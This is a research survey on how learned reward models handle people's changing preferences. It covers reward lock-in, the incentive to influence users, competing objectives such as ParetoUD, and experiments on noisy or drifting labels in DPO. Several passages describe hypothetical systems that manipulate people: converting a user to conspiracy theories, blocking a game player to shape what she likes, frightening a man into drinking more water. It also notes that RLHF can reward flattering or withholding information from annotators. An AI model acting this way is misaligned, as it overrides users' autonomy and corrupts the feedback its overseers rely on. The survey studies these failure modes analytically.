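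If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns the reward, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, the system will influence him back, even though he now rates this at −100. This effect is called reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a therapy chatbot whose developer fits a reward model to a patient who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging patterns that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

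A robot can also lock in preferences by preventing new experiences. The researchers imagine a robot helping someone play Overcooked, a cooking video game. At first the player enjoys only delivering soups, but doing a task makes her like it more, so if she puts an onion in a pot, she will start to enjoy that too and deliver fewer soups. A robot that serves her original reward therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise her score. A robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to make her like handling onions, because each soup needs three of them and she can then earn more reward. It might block the plates until she takes up onions.

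Retraining the reward model at intervals may not help. Suppose believing Bob has a 1% chance each day of returning to his natural state, and the system needs one day to change him back. He will be a believer on about 99% of days, so a monthly survey will almost always reach him while he is one, and the results will support the old reward. The developer will see converged scores and consistent answers from Bob, which are two of the three kinds of stability, because the system changes his preferences back whenever they revert.

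Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps learning a user's values, but with a delay. The user has values V, the assistant's estimate of them is M, and E is the set of values that would best suit the user's circumstances. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, while V moves a fraction α towards M and a fraction w towards E. Because M lags behind V, the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate of their earlier values. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of neighbours.

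Leave those two additions out, and let E move at a steady speed v. The estimate M can keep pace only if it trails the user by v/λ. Its pull then holds the user back, and the rules imply that the user trails E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the values of a user without an assistant trail E by 0.10. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 triples this gap to 0.30. If the assistant learns ten times faster, the gap is 0.12. If it never updates, the user's values move half as fast as E and keep falling further behind. Tomašev and colleagues also conclude, from their own analysis and simulations, that an assistant whose alignment doesn't adapt risks locking in old values.

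Faster updating works here because the user's circumstances keep influencing V whatever the assistant does. In the conspiracy example, by contrast, only chance returns Bob to his natural state while the system is active. Retraining is therefore more likely to undo lock-in when much of a person's experience comes from outside the system. Even then, the user may not notice a problem. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when M is close to V, so heavy use can continue while both are far from E, which they call a trust trap. They simulate the users and assume that stronger alignment brings stronger influence, so their results show a possible mechanism but don't measure its size in real people.

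### Serving a preference can change it

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he doesn't pursue it. An assistant serving this preference could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

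By Derek's initial standard, the assistant should make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. But this replaces his ambition with an aversion, and from then on he rates his life at −10 per step. The assistant aims to give him the life he wanted, and living it changes his preferences as a side effect. The researchers show that choosing other numbers can make his later dissatisfaction arbitrarily large.

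They also describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. The result rises from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original standard, but it rates −5 by his new standard because he is anxious and still short of his target.

### Eight objectives

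Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose ratings count. Each one gives the system a definite goal, even when it is unclear whose ratings should count.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the ratings the person gives at each step | The person living through a moment should judge it | It favours turning people into those who give higher ratings |
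| Final reward | The sum over all steps, rated by the person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system can gain by persuading people of anything |
| Initial reward | The sum over all steps, rated by the person as they were at the start | Changing the person doesn't change the standard | It can lock preferences in, or change them as in Derek's case |
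| Natural shifts reward | The sum over all steps, each rated by the person as they would have been then without the system | It allows for changes the system didn't cause | It gives no credit for improving on those changes, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of the person's preferences as it would have been | It rules out influence | It rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
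| Myopic reward | The person's rating of the next step only | The system gains nothing from changing later ratings | Some influence pays at once, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | The sum over all steps, rated from one chosen cognitive state | It can use the person's best judgement | Somebody has to choose the state, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the system needs a policy that every reachable state rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one state without a loss to another | No version of the person ends up worse off by their own standard | Often only inaction qualifies |

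Existing training methods match these rows only loosely, and which row fits can depend on what counts as a step. In standard RLHF, annotators rate a response after they have read all of it. If each word or word fragment is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, and the model can get higher ratings by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them. If each turn of a conversation is a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training usually scores only the next response. IRL resembles initial reward if giving demonstrations doesn't change the person.

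When the data come from several cognitive states, as they did for the annotator who was learning to program, the fitted reward is a blend of the rewards from those states. A system that maximises this blend treats it as the privileged reward, although nobody chose the state it corresponds to and the annotator was never in that state.

### Why changing the horizon is not enough

Carroll and colleagues show that shortening or lengthening a system's planning horizon can remove the incentive for influence, but either change can also backfire. A developer might try a shorter horizon because a two-step horizon protected Bob. Other researchers have recommended longer horizons.

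They say a policy influences a person if it changes how the person's reward function is likely to develop, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect, so the incentive can exist even if the system gains nothing from the change itself.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it makes influence that lowers reward at first less worthwhile. But some influence raises reward immediately. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system chooses clickbait if it looks only one step ahead and avoids it if it looks further. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let the system discover how to addict its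 users.

No single threshold separates safe horizons from unsafe ones. In one constructed example, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15. In another example, influence is best for every odd horizon and for no even one. The researchers don't expect to find such alternation in practice, but it means that no rule about horizon length holds in general.

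A developer may also be wrong about how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, then retrains its predictions on the resulting behaviour. The site chooses only one recommendation at a time, but the predicted watch time depends on what it will recommend later, so each round of retraining improves the whole sequence. Carroll and colleagues prove that this loop converges to the policy that reinforcement learning would find for the whole session, if the predictions are accurate enough and the environment stays the same. Regular retraining, which developers might use to keep up with changing preferences, can therefore make a system that chooses one step at a time behave as if it planned far ahead.

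### Requiring every reachable preference to agree

The researchers propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. This requires that the person would rate the policy at least as high as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Inaction always passes this test, so the system also looks for a policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is rated higher in one state and at least as high in the rest.

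ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either case would rate both careers above staying stuck, as Taylor does now. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which, so the system could end up choosing Taylor's career by an arbitrary tie-break.

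In Bob's case, each act of influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so only inaction qualifies. ParetoUD selects inaction in four of the paper's five main examples. Carroll and colleagues accept this as its main weakness and suggest that when only inaction qualifies, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The requirement could become stricter as systems become more persuasive. A state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including policies the system would never use. If the system could persuade Alice to rate every kind of help below inaction, her preferences in that state would rule out all help, even if the system would never persuade her to hold them. A less persuasive assistant that couldn't produce that state would still be allowed to help.

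In the fifth example, the man wants to drink more water, and ParetoUD selects the policy that frightens him. Every version of him would rather he drank two units than one, so all of them rate the policy above inaction. Yet his rating of his own life falls from −1 to −5. Each version includes its own level of anxiety in its ratings of both policies, so the anxiety cancels when it compares them, and no version objects to becoming more anxious. The researchers acknowledge that the formalism doesn't let a reward function directly rate a change from one reward function to another.

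ParetoUD uses only comparisons within each state, which a developer can learn from people's choices, but it can miss a change that leaves someone feeling worse. Real-time reward registers that change, but it depends on a common scale that choices don't provide.

Inaction is also a debatable baseline. For social media, researchers have variously compared the recommender with a reverse chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform. A policy can pass the test against one of these and fail against another.

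### Identical numbers, different verdicts

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her on the sofa. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

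Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any objective that uses only the states, actions and ratings must give the same answer to both. If the right answers differ, the developer needs information about why the person's preferences changed.

One objection is that the model left out something relevant, and that a complete description would distinguish the cases. The researchers partly agree, but they doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant as a reward. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can express any of these objectives if each state includes the full history, so even after adding the cognitive state to the description of the world, the developer still has to choose which objective to express.

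### Theories of legitimate change

Philosophers have proposed tests for when steering someone's choices is acceptable. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that they are better off. This test permits nudging Diana, but it also permits converting Bob, who is glad of the conversion once he is a believer. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can cause the person to approve of it, so he requires them to endorse it both before and after. If the ratings in the example capture all of Bob's and Diana's judgement, Pettigrew's test rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out the trainer's nudging of Diana. Unambiguous desirability extends his test to policies with many steps.

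Pettigrew's fuller theory can separate the two cases. Under it, a person's overall judgement gives some weight to the values they hold at other times. If the ratings above share a common scale, influencing the person is better than doing nothing when their changed self gets more than about 35% of the weight (110/310). So the trainer should nudge Diana if her tired self gives her energised self half the weight, but the system should leave Bob alone if his natural self gives his believing self a tenth.

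The answer then depends entirely on the weights, which may also change. The believing Bob would probably give his current state most of the weight. Carroll and colleagues add that if someone reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices can produce inconsistent plans.

Another approach is to consider how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A system has good reason to follow a later answer if it reflects a well-formed preference, and less reason if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them. The paper suggests reweighting the data for legitimate changes and using noise-robust training for random variation.

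The choice between these remedies can reverse the result. For the person who switched from mostly choosing A to mostly choosing B halfway through the data, using only her recent answers favours B, while treating all her answers as noisy reports of one preference still favours A. Her answers alone don't show which approach is right.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and focus on governing how preferences develop. They argue that people have several layers of preference at once: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In their view, a system should keep changes in these layers coherent, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. It should also leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain.

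The layers plausibly explain the difference between Diana and Bob. Even while tired, Diana may be committed to getting fit, so the nudge serves one of her existing preferences over a passing want. Natural Bob has no standing commitment to become a conspiracy theorist. But a developer would have to identify the layers from behaviour, and Kanwal and Tran stress that asking people about their preferences helps to shape them. The criteria can also conflict, since a religious conversion may be acceptable on reflection and still break sharply with everything the person valued before.

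Limits on how much a system can influence people's preferences would be easier to enforce than judgements about whether the influence is good, but they would treat good and bad changes alike. For example, a good teacher may change a student's preferences more than a year of clickbait does.

### Idealised preferences

Another reply is that the system should serve the preference the person would have under ideal conditions, rather than the earlier or later one. In Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, the standard is the judgment of someone fully informed and impartial. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, it is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they aspire to be. Both are versions of privileged reward in the table above.

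On this view, the ratings Bob gives as a believer have little authority if he gives them only because of false beliefs, and Alice's have less if she has forgotten why she wanted to eat well. Such ratings would count as preference errors.

Carroll and colleagues' main objection is that nobody can collect comparisons from an ideal person. A developer could try to infer the ideal answers by correcting real ones for bias, but this requires assumptions about how people are irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply them. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that every person has a single "true" reward to recover. Derek before he becomes a poet and Derek afterwards might disagree even if they were equally informed.

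In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for explaining behaviour by stable tastes and changing circumstances. If they are right, better models could eventually attribute much of the apparent change in preferences to beliefs, moods and habits, while the underlying reward stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues leave this possibility open, but point out that developers have to act on the rewards they can learn now, and those do change. Even if a system learned a person's ideal reward correctly, serving it could lead the person to abandon it, as serving Derek's ambition did.

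### Agreed standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, and their co-authors reject the premise these proposals share. They argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

This can explain why identical ratings call for different actions. People who sign up with a trainer expect some unwelcome encouragement, so the standards for trainers could permit it. The standards for a news service could forbid drawing readers into conspiracy theories, no matter how much the readers later enjoyed them. Alice's assistant could follow a rule about advance instructions, such as letting her cancel them only after a day's delay. None of these rules requires adding up Alice's ratings across different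 states of mind.

Relying on agreement leaves the negotiators to decide which advance instructions should bind and how much persuasion a role allows. They may disagree with one another for the same reasons that Alice disagrees with herself. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function can in principle encode norms, and that their formalism could describe a society whose collective preferences change. Such a society could also lock in its standards if the systems that follow those standards shape what people consider normal.

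People can write standards down and revise them in public, so a change to them would often be easier to notice than a change in one user's ratings. But a developer who uses comparisons to teach a system the standards still has to estimate them from annotators' judgements, with the same risks of error, inconsistency and drift.

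## Training experiments with planted errors and drift

Nobody knows a real annotator's preferences well enough to check a trained system against them. Researchers therefore build a dataset whose right answers they know, alter some of the labels in a known way, train a system on the altered data and measure how far it ends up from the original target. If they also train a system on the unaltered labels, they can compare the two to see how much worse the altered labels made the result.

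These experiments can test a method in a real language model, where training stops early and the network is more complicated than most convergence proofs allow. They can't show that people make the planted mistakes. Random label flips don't reproduce the errors of an annotator who tends to pick the longer answer, and an abrupt switch between reward models doesn't reproduce a change in someone's taste over a year. Many experiments also measure only accuracy, the share of new pairs that the system ranks correctly, and not whether the reward gaps are the right size.

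### Random flips

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study two types of noise. In "mislabeled" data, they reverse each label with the same probability ε. In "uncertain" data, they label the better response as preferred with probability σ(gap/ω), where gap is the difference between the two responses' rewards, so errors are most common on pairs with similar rewards. Raising ω from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 25% to 37% for a gap of 1.10, and from 1% to 9% for a gap of 4.60. With ω = 1, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so Im and Li count as noise what is ordinary variation in people's choices under that standard model.

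Their theorem concerns a simplified task with two possible responses. Each prompt is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the points form two clusters, one for each correct response. N is the number of training examples, and s measures how tightly packed the clusters are. The condition on the flip rate is

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + s)/s) · √(log N / N) )

If this holds and the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model very probably misranks at most this fraction of new pairs:

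C · exp( −d s² / (5(2 + s)) )

Here C is a constant. The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the bound on errors, so the guarantee is the same for any flip rate below the threshold. The threshold approaches one half as N grows. Packing matters a great deal. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ for s = 1 but 0.47 for s = 1/8, which is hardly better than guessing. The proof covers only the early part of training, before the model begins to memorise individual flipped labels.

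The full version of the theorem has conditions that practically no dataset meets. It requires cos φ to be below 0.2 and tan φ to be at most √(log N), where 2φ is the angle between the cluster centres and N is the number of examples. Both can hold only if log N is greater than 24, which takes more than 26 billion examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what makes training robust than for calculating how much noise a real dataset can tolerate.

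Im and Li trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which contain statements for and against particular traits. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the preference labels, in steps of five points, and tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops penalising a pair once its reward gap is large enough. The model represents statements for and against a "willingness to make acausal trades" very differently, and accuracy on this trait held up until the share of flipped labels was fairly high. The model represents statements for and against a "desire to remove safety precautions" more similarly, and accuracy on that trait soon began to fall linearly. The results for uncertain labels followed the same pattern.

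Separation probably helps because similar prompts share an answer, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, as they do when many people judge a single pair. Separation also depends on the model. On the safety trait, Im and Li measured a separation of 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for its instruction-tuned version, and the models with greater separation were more robust to flipped labels. They suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-aware method if it is small.

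### Correcting for a known flip rate

One such method is robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*. It replaces the DPO loss L with

[(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(rejected, chosen) is the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. Subtracting this term cancels what the flips add on average, so the expected robust loss on flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

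The correction requires the flip rate, which developers usually have to guess. Take the earlier example of a 75% preference with 20% of labels flipped, where A's recorded share q is 65%. If the developer assumes a flip rate of e, the robust loss is lowest when the model predicts a share of

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

The table shows the results for different guesses. The last column is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A over B when the penalty weight is 0.1.

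| Assumed flip rate | Fitted share for A | Reward gap | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 65% | 0.62 | 488 |
| 10% | 69% | 0.79 | 2,656 |
| 20% (correct) | 75% | 1.10 | 59,049 |
| 30% | 87.5% | 1.95 | 282 million |
| 35% or more | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while guessing too high exaggerates the preference, and from 35% upwards a larger gap always lowers the loss. Stronger preferences reach this point at lower guesses. A 99% preference has a recorded share of 79.4%, so its gap grows without limit if the developer assumes a flip rate of 21%, only one point above the true rate. Any guess below 50% still puts the two responses in the right order, so testing accuracy on this pair would not reveal the mistake.

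Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid infinite gaps in their proof by limiting the size of the model's parameters. They show that, for policies that depend on a weighted sum of features, flips multiply the bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε) when the method uses the correct flip rate, ε. At a flip rate of 40%, the bound is five times as large, and the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons to bring it back down to its level without flips.

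The researchers tested the method by having the language model GPT-2 large complete the openings of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and preferred the more positive completion in each pair. The researchers then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward for ordinary DPO was 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean data. Robust DPO reached 0.99 even with the flipped labels. Conservative DPO, an older correction, reached 0.83. It mixes the two losses with positive weights, which makes the fitted gaps even smaller. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the robust loss raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

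This experiment suits the correction well. The researchers supplied the true flip rate, and the classifier always prefers the same review in a pair, so no reward gap could be too large. If the classifier had preferred that review only 60% of the time, a method that overstated the preference might have scored worse.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested robust DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy. At 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, against 46% for ordinary DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. But this doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the test labels come from the same annotators and contain the same kinds of error, and because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

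*CompassDPO* (2026) reports less favourable results for robust DPO. The experiments used a public safety dataset with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, and tested the systems on clean labels. Robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method did best at every rate. The safety task is probably also harder than telling a positive film review from a negative one.

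### Flip rates in real data

Published figures for the flip rate vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as a rule-of-thumb range for most real annotation noise. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) states that noise in preference datasets may exceed 20%, and Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If all disagreements among InstructGPT's labellers were independent mistakes, their agreement rate would imply a flip rate of about 16%, but this figure excludes mistakes that the labellers share.

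A single flip rate may not describe labeling errors correctly. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when the rate varies between examples, with the average replacing ε, but this can fail if the rate depends on the responses' content. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests flips that depend on the features of the responses. When the features had a lopsided distribution, these flips pulled DPO's weights away from the true direction, so the system learned the wrong trade-off between features, not just a weaker version of the right one. The paper's method, which gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable, reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction.

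Another approach is to find the flipped labels and discount them. In the same paper, two other methods detected nearly every planted flip, but one also flagged 14% to 18% of the correct comparisons and the other 28% to 37%. The paper's own method wrongly flagged far fewer when the researchers tuned it on clean validation data, but developers rarely have such data for real annotators. A label that looks like an error may also come from someone with an unusual preference.

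### Giving old comparisons less weight

When a preference has changed, the old labels were correct at the time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, therefore weight comparisons by age. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), minimises

−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h)

The sum runs over all comparisons. Here t is the time step at which a person made the comparison, T is the present step, and h is the reward gap that the system's probabilities imply. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ.

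Suppose a person chose A over B 80% of the time over a long history, but only 30% of the time in the last ten steps. With equal numbers of comparisons per step, the weighted share for A is 0.3 + 0.5γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.95 this is 60%, so the system still favours A, which she no longer prefers. B would move ahead 18 steps after the change. With γ = 0.8 the share is 35%, and B moves ahead after five steps.

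The lower discount leaves less data to learn from. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is about five full steps' worth of data for γ = 0.8 and 20 for γ = 0.95. Because the weight is spread over more steps than that, the standard error matches that of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted steps, which is nine for γ = 0.8 and 39 for γ = 0.95. With 20 comparisons per step and a steady share of 30%, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.16 for γ = 0.8 and 0.08 for γ = 0.95. As with a fixed window of recent behaviour, collecting data for longer at the same pace doesn't reduce these errors, so the estimate never fully converges for a fixed γ.

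Son and colleagues' theorem therefore moves γ closer to 1 as the record gets longer. It bounds the regret, the expected reward that the system loses compared with the best one for the person's present preferences:

regret = Õ( d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4) )

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. B is an upper limit on how far the true reward weights move over the whole record. The preferences may drift or jump in any pattern within that limit. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a bound proportional to 1/√n.

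The developer must know B, the total change in preferences, in advance to set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). If preferences change and comparisons arrive at steady rates, B grows in proportion to n. The bound then grows like n^(1/4) and guarantees nothing, however much data the developer collects. It shrinks to zero only if B grows more slowly than √n, so the theorem ensures convergence to present preferences only if those preferences change less and less over time.

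### Simulated changes of opinion

In a small simulation, Son and colleagues rotated the true reward weights over the middle third of 100 steps and held them fixed before and after. With a rotation length of about 3.1 and eight features, the theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did much worse. A sliding window, which drops all comparisons older than a cutoff, did about as well in the end if its length was right. The best length was 33 steps, which covers exactly the steps after the rotation finished.

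To test language models, the researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answer shares for different countries. They started with American answers and moved gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, keeping only answer pairs on which the two countries clearly differed. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 comparisons and tested it on the second country's preferences for new questions. The model ranked more than 60% of the pairs correctly when trained with NS-DPO, and around 55% when trained with DPO or IPO.

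With γ = 0.95, about 82% of the weight falls on the final third of the record, when the answers already matched the second country's. Ordinary DPO weights each third equally and learns something close to the midpoint between the two countries. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the change itself, made no meaningful difference.

In another experiment, Son and colleagues labelled the early comparisons with one existing reward model, PairRM, and switched to another, ArmoRM, at step 51, 66 or 81 out of 100. They also varied the proportion of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. After the switch, the old label on such a pair is effectively flipped. If the models always disagree and the switch comes at step 81, 80% of the labels are the opposite of what ArmoRM would give. Ordinary DPO should then learn the old preferences, and robust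 DPO can't help because the flip rate is above one half. With γ = 0.95, the old labels carry only about 35% of the weight, so the new labels outweigh them.

The results fit this calculation. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition, while DPO failed to learn the new preferences when most labels had changed. In this experiment and a similar one whose labels switched from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points. Its lead was largest when the switch came late and the models disagreed on most pairs. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. The methods also did equally well with no switch, so discounting reduced accuracy only slightly here even when it was unnecessary.

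In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. For the person whose preference changed ten steps ago, their formula gives a γ of 0.54 and a weighted share almost exactly equal to her current 30%. Without the date, a developer would have to choose between reacting quickly to a change and averaging out noise. None of the experiments tested a preference that was still changing when training stopped. The labels came from survey percentages and reward models, not from people who had changed their minds.

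### Training in repeated rounds

A model trained with NS-DPO stays fixed after training. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will interact with a model that reflects past preferences, and they compare this to the initial reward objective of Carroll and colleagues. Developers can retrain at intervals, but each experiment above covers a single round of training. Son and colleagues leave learning from a continuing stream of data to future work, and Im and Li call it an open question.

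Whether repeated rounds of training settle depends partly on which system each round starts from. Suppose a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, and the developer fits this preference perfectly in every round. With a penalty weight of 1, training triples the odds of A over B relative to the starting system. Rounds that all start from the original system therefore give the same result, but if each round starts from the latest system, the odds triple every time and reach 59,049 times the original after ten rounds. The system then produces A almost every time, even though the person's preference and the reward estimate haven't changed.

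This also slows the system's response to later changes in her preferences. Suppose that after the ten rounds she begins to choose A only 30% of the time. Each new round multiplies the odds by 3/7, so it takes 13 rounds to bring them below their original level. A developer who restarts from the original system needs only one round to bring them below that level.

Restarting costs more computing, and a system that trains only on the newest data may forget useful lessons from the past. Continual-learning methods try to prevent this, for example by penalising departures from the previous system's predictions. Suppose the developer adds such a penalty with weight λ to the reward model's loss, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old prediction to the new one. If the previous model predicted a share of p for A and the new data show a share of q, the new model predicts

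(q + λp) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, if a preference has fallen from 80% to 30%, the prediction is 55% after the first round, 42.5% after the second and 36% after the third, and it approaches 30% in later rounds. The penalty is equivalent to weighting old comparisons by age with γ = λ/(1 + λ), where each round counts as one step. A penalty weight of 4 corresponds to γ = 0.8, and 19 to γ = 0.95.

If the developer instead keeps penalising departures from the original model, the prediction stays at 55% in every later round, which is stable but wrong. The penalty preserves outdated preferences as strongly as useful lessons because it depends only on what the old model predicted, not on why the new data differ.

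These calculations also assume that the new comparisons don't depend on the system. When they do, the oscillations that Chen and colleagues found with cyclic preferences can keep successive rounds from settling.

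## What repeated questioning shows about people's preferences

Researchers added the errors and drift in those training experiments themselves, so the results can't show how often real people change their answers. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again. A different answer may mean that the person made a mistake, changed their mind, or never had a preference.

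### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions at different times, their answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this finding to RLHF. They call answers given without a stable opinion non-attitudes, and explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

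In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. They may also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which describe the same fact. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift and dependence on framing among the reasons human preferences don't meet the conditions for a single utility function to represent them.

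Such preferences may become more stable with experience. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely for the idea that people may start with complicated ways of deciding and simplify them as they make more choices.

These accounts predict different results when a researcher repeats a comparison. A person with no opinion should contradict herself about half the time. Someone who constructs her preferences should be fairly consistent while the wording and context stay the same, but not when they change. Someone still learning what she thinks should become more consistent with practice.

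### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants attended up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart on average. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in random order to make the repeats harder to recognise.

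The repeated scenarios varied in difficulty. In an easy one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second did better on all seven other features. In a harder one, the first patient had three children, a normal weight, a daily drink and two violent crimes on record. The other was obese, had no children, didn't drink and had no criminal record.

Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the scenario. People were most consistent on the two easy scenarios.

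These percentages understate how often people contradict themselves. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, two of her answers will conflict in 32% of cases (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Guessing also produces an average below 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often. Someone who tosses a coin for each of six answers will depart from it only 34% of the time on average, so 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

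People were less consistent when their answers to other scenarios implied that the two patients were nearly tied, when they took more features into account, and when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes aren't just random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts less consistency for near-ties even if the reward never changes, because noise reverses a choice more easily when the reward gap is small. Close decisions also tend to be slow, so the response times don't show that anyone's preferences had changed.

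The researchers' test for a change in priorities is more informative. They fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Sixty noisy answers give only rough estimates of the eight feature weights, so two sessions' models will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. That error should not grow with the time between sessions, so the decline in agreement is some evidence of real drift.

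### Four groups of participants

The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed their focus in the same way, but started with more features |
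| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights the most |

The narrowing in the first two groups fits Hoeffler and Ariely's account, in which people simplify as they gain experience. Fatigue could also explain it, since each session took about 22 minutes and looking at one feature is easier than looking at eight. The researchers consider both explanations and can't choose between them.

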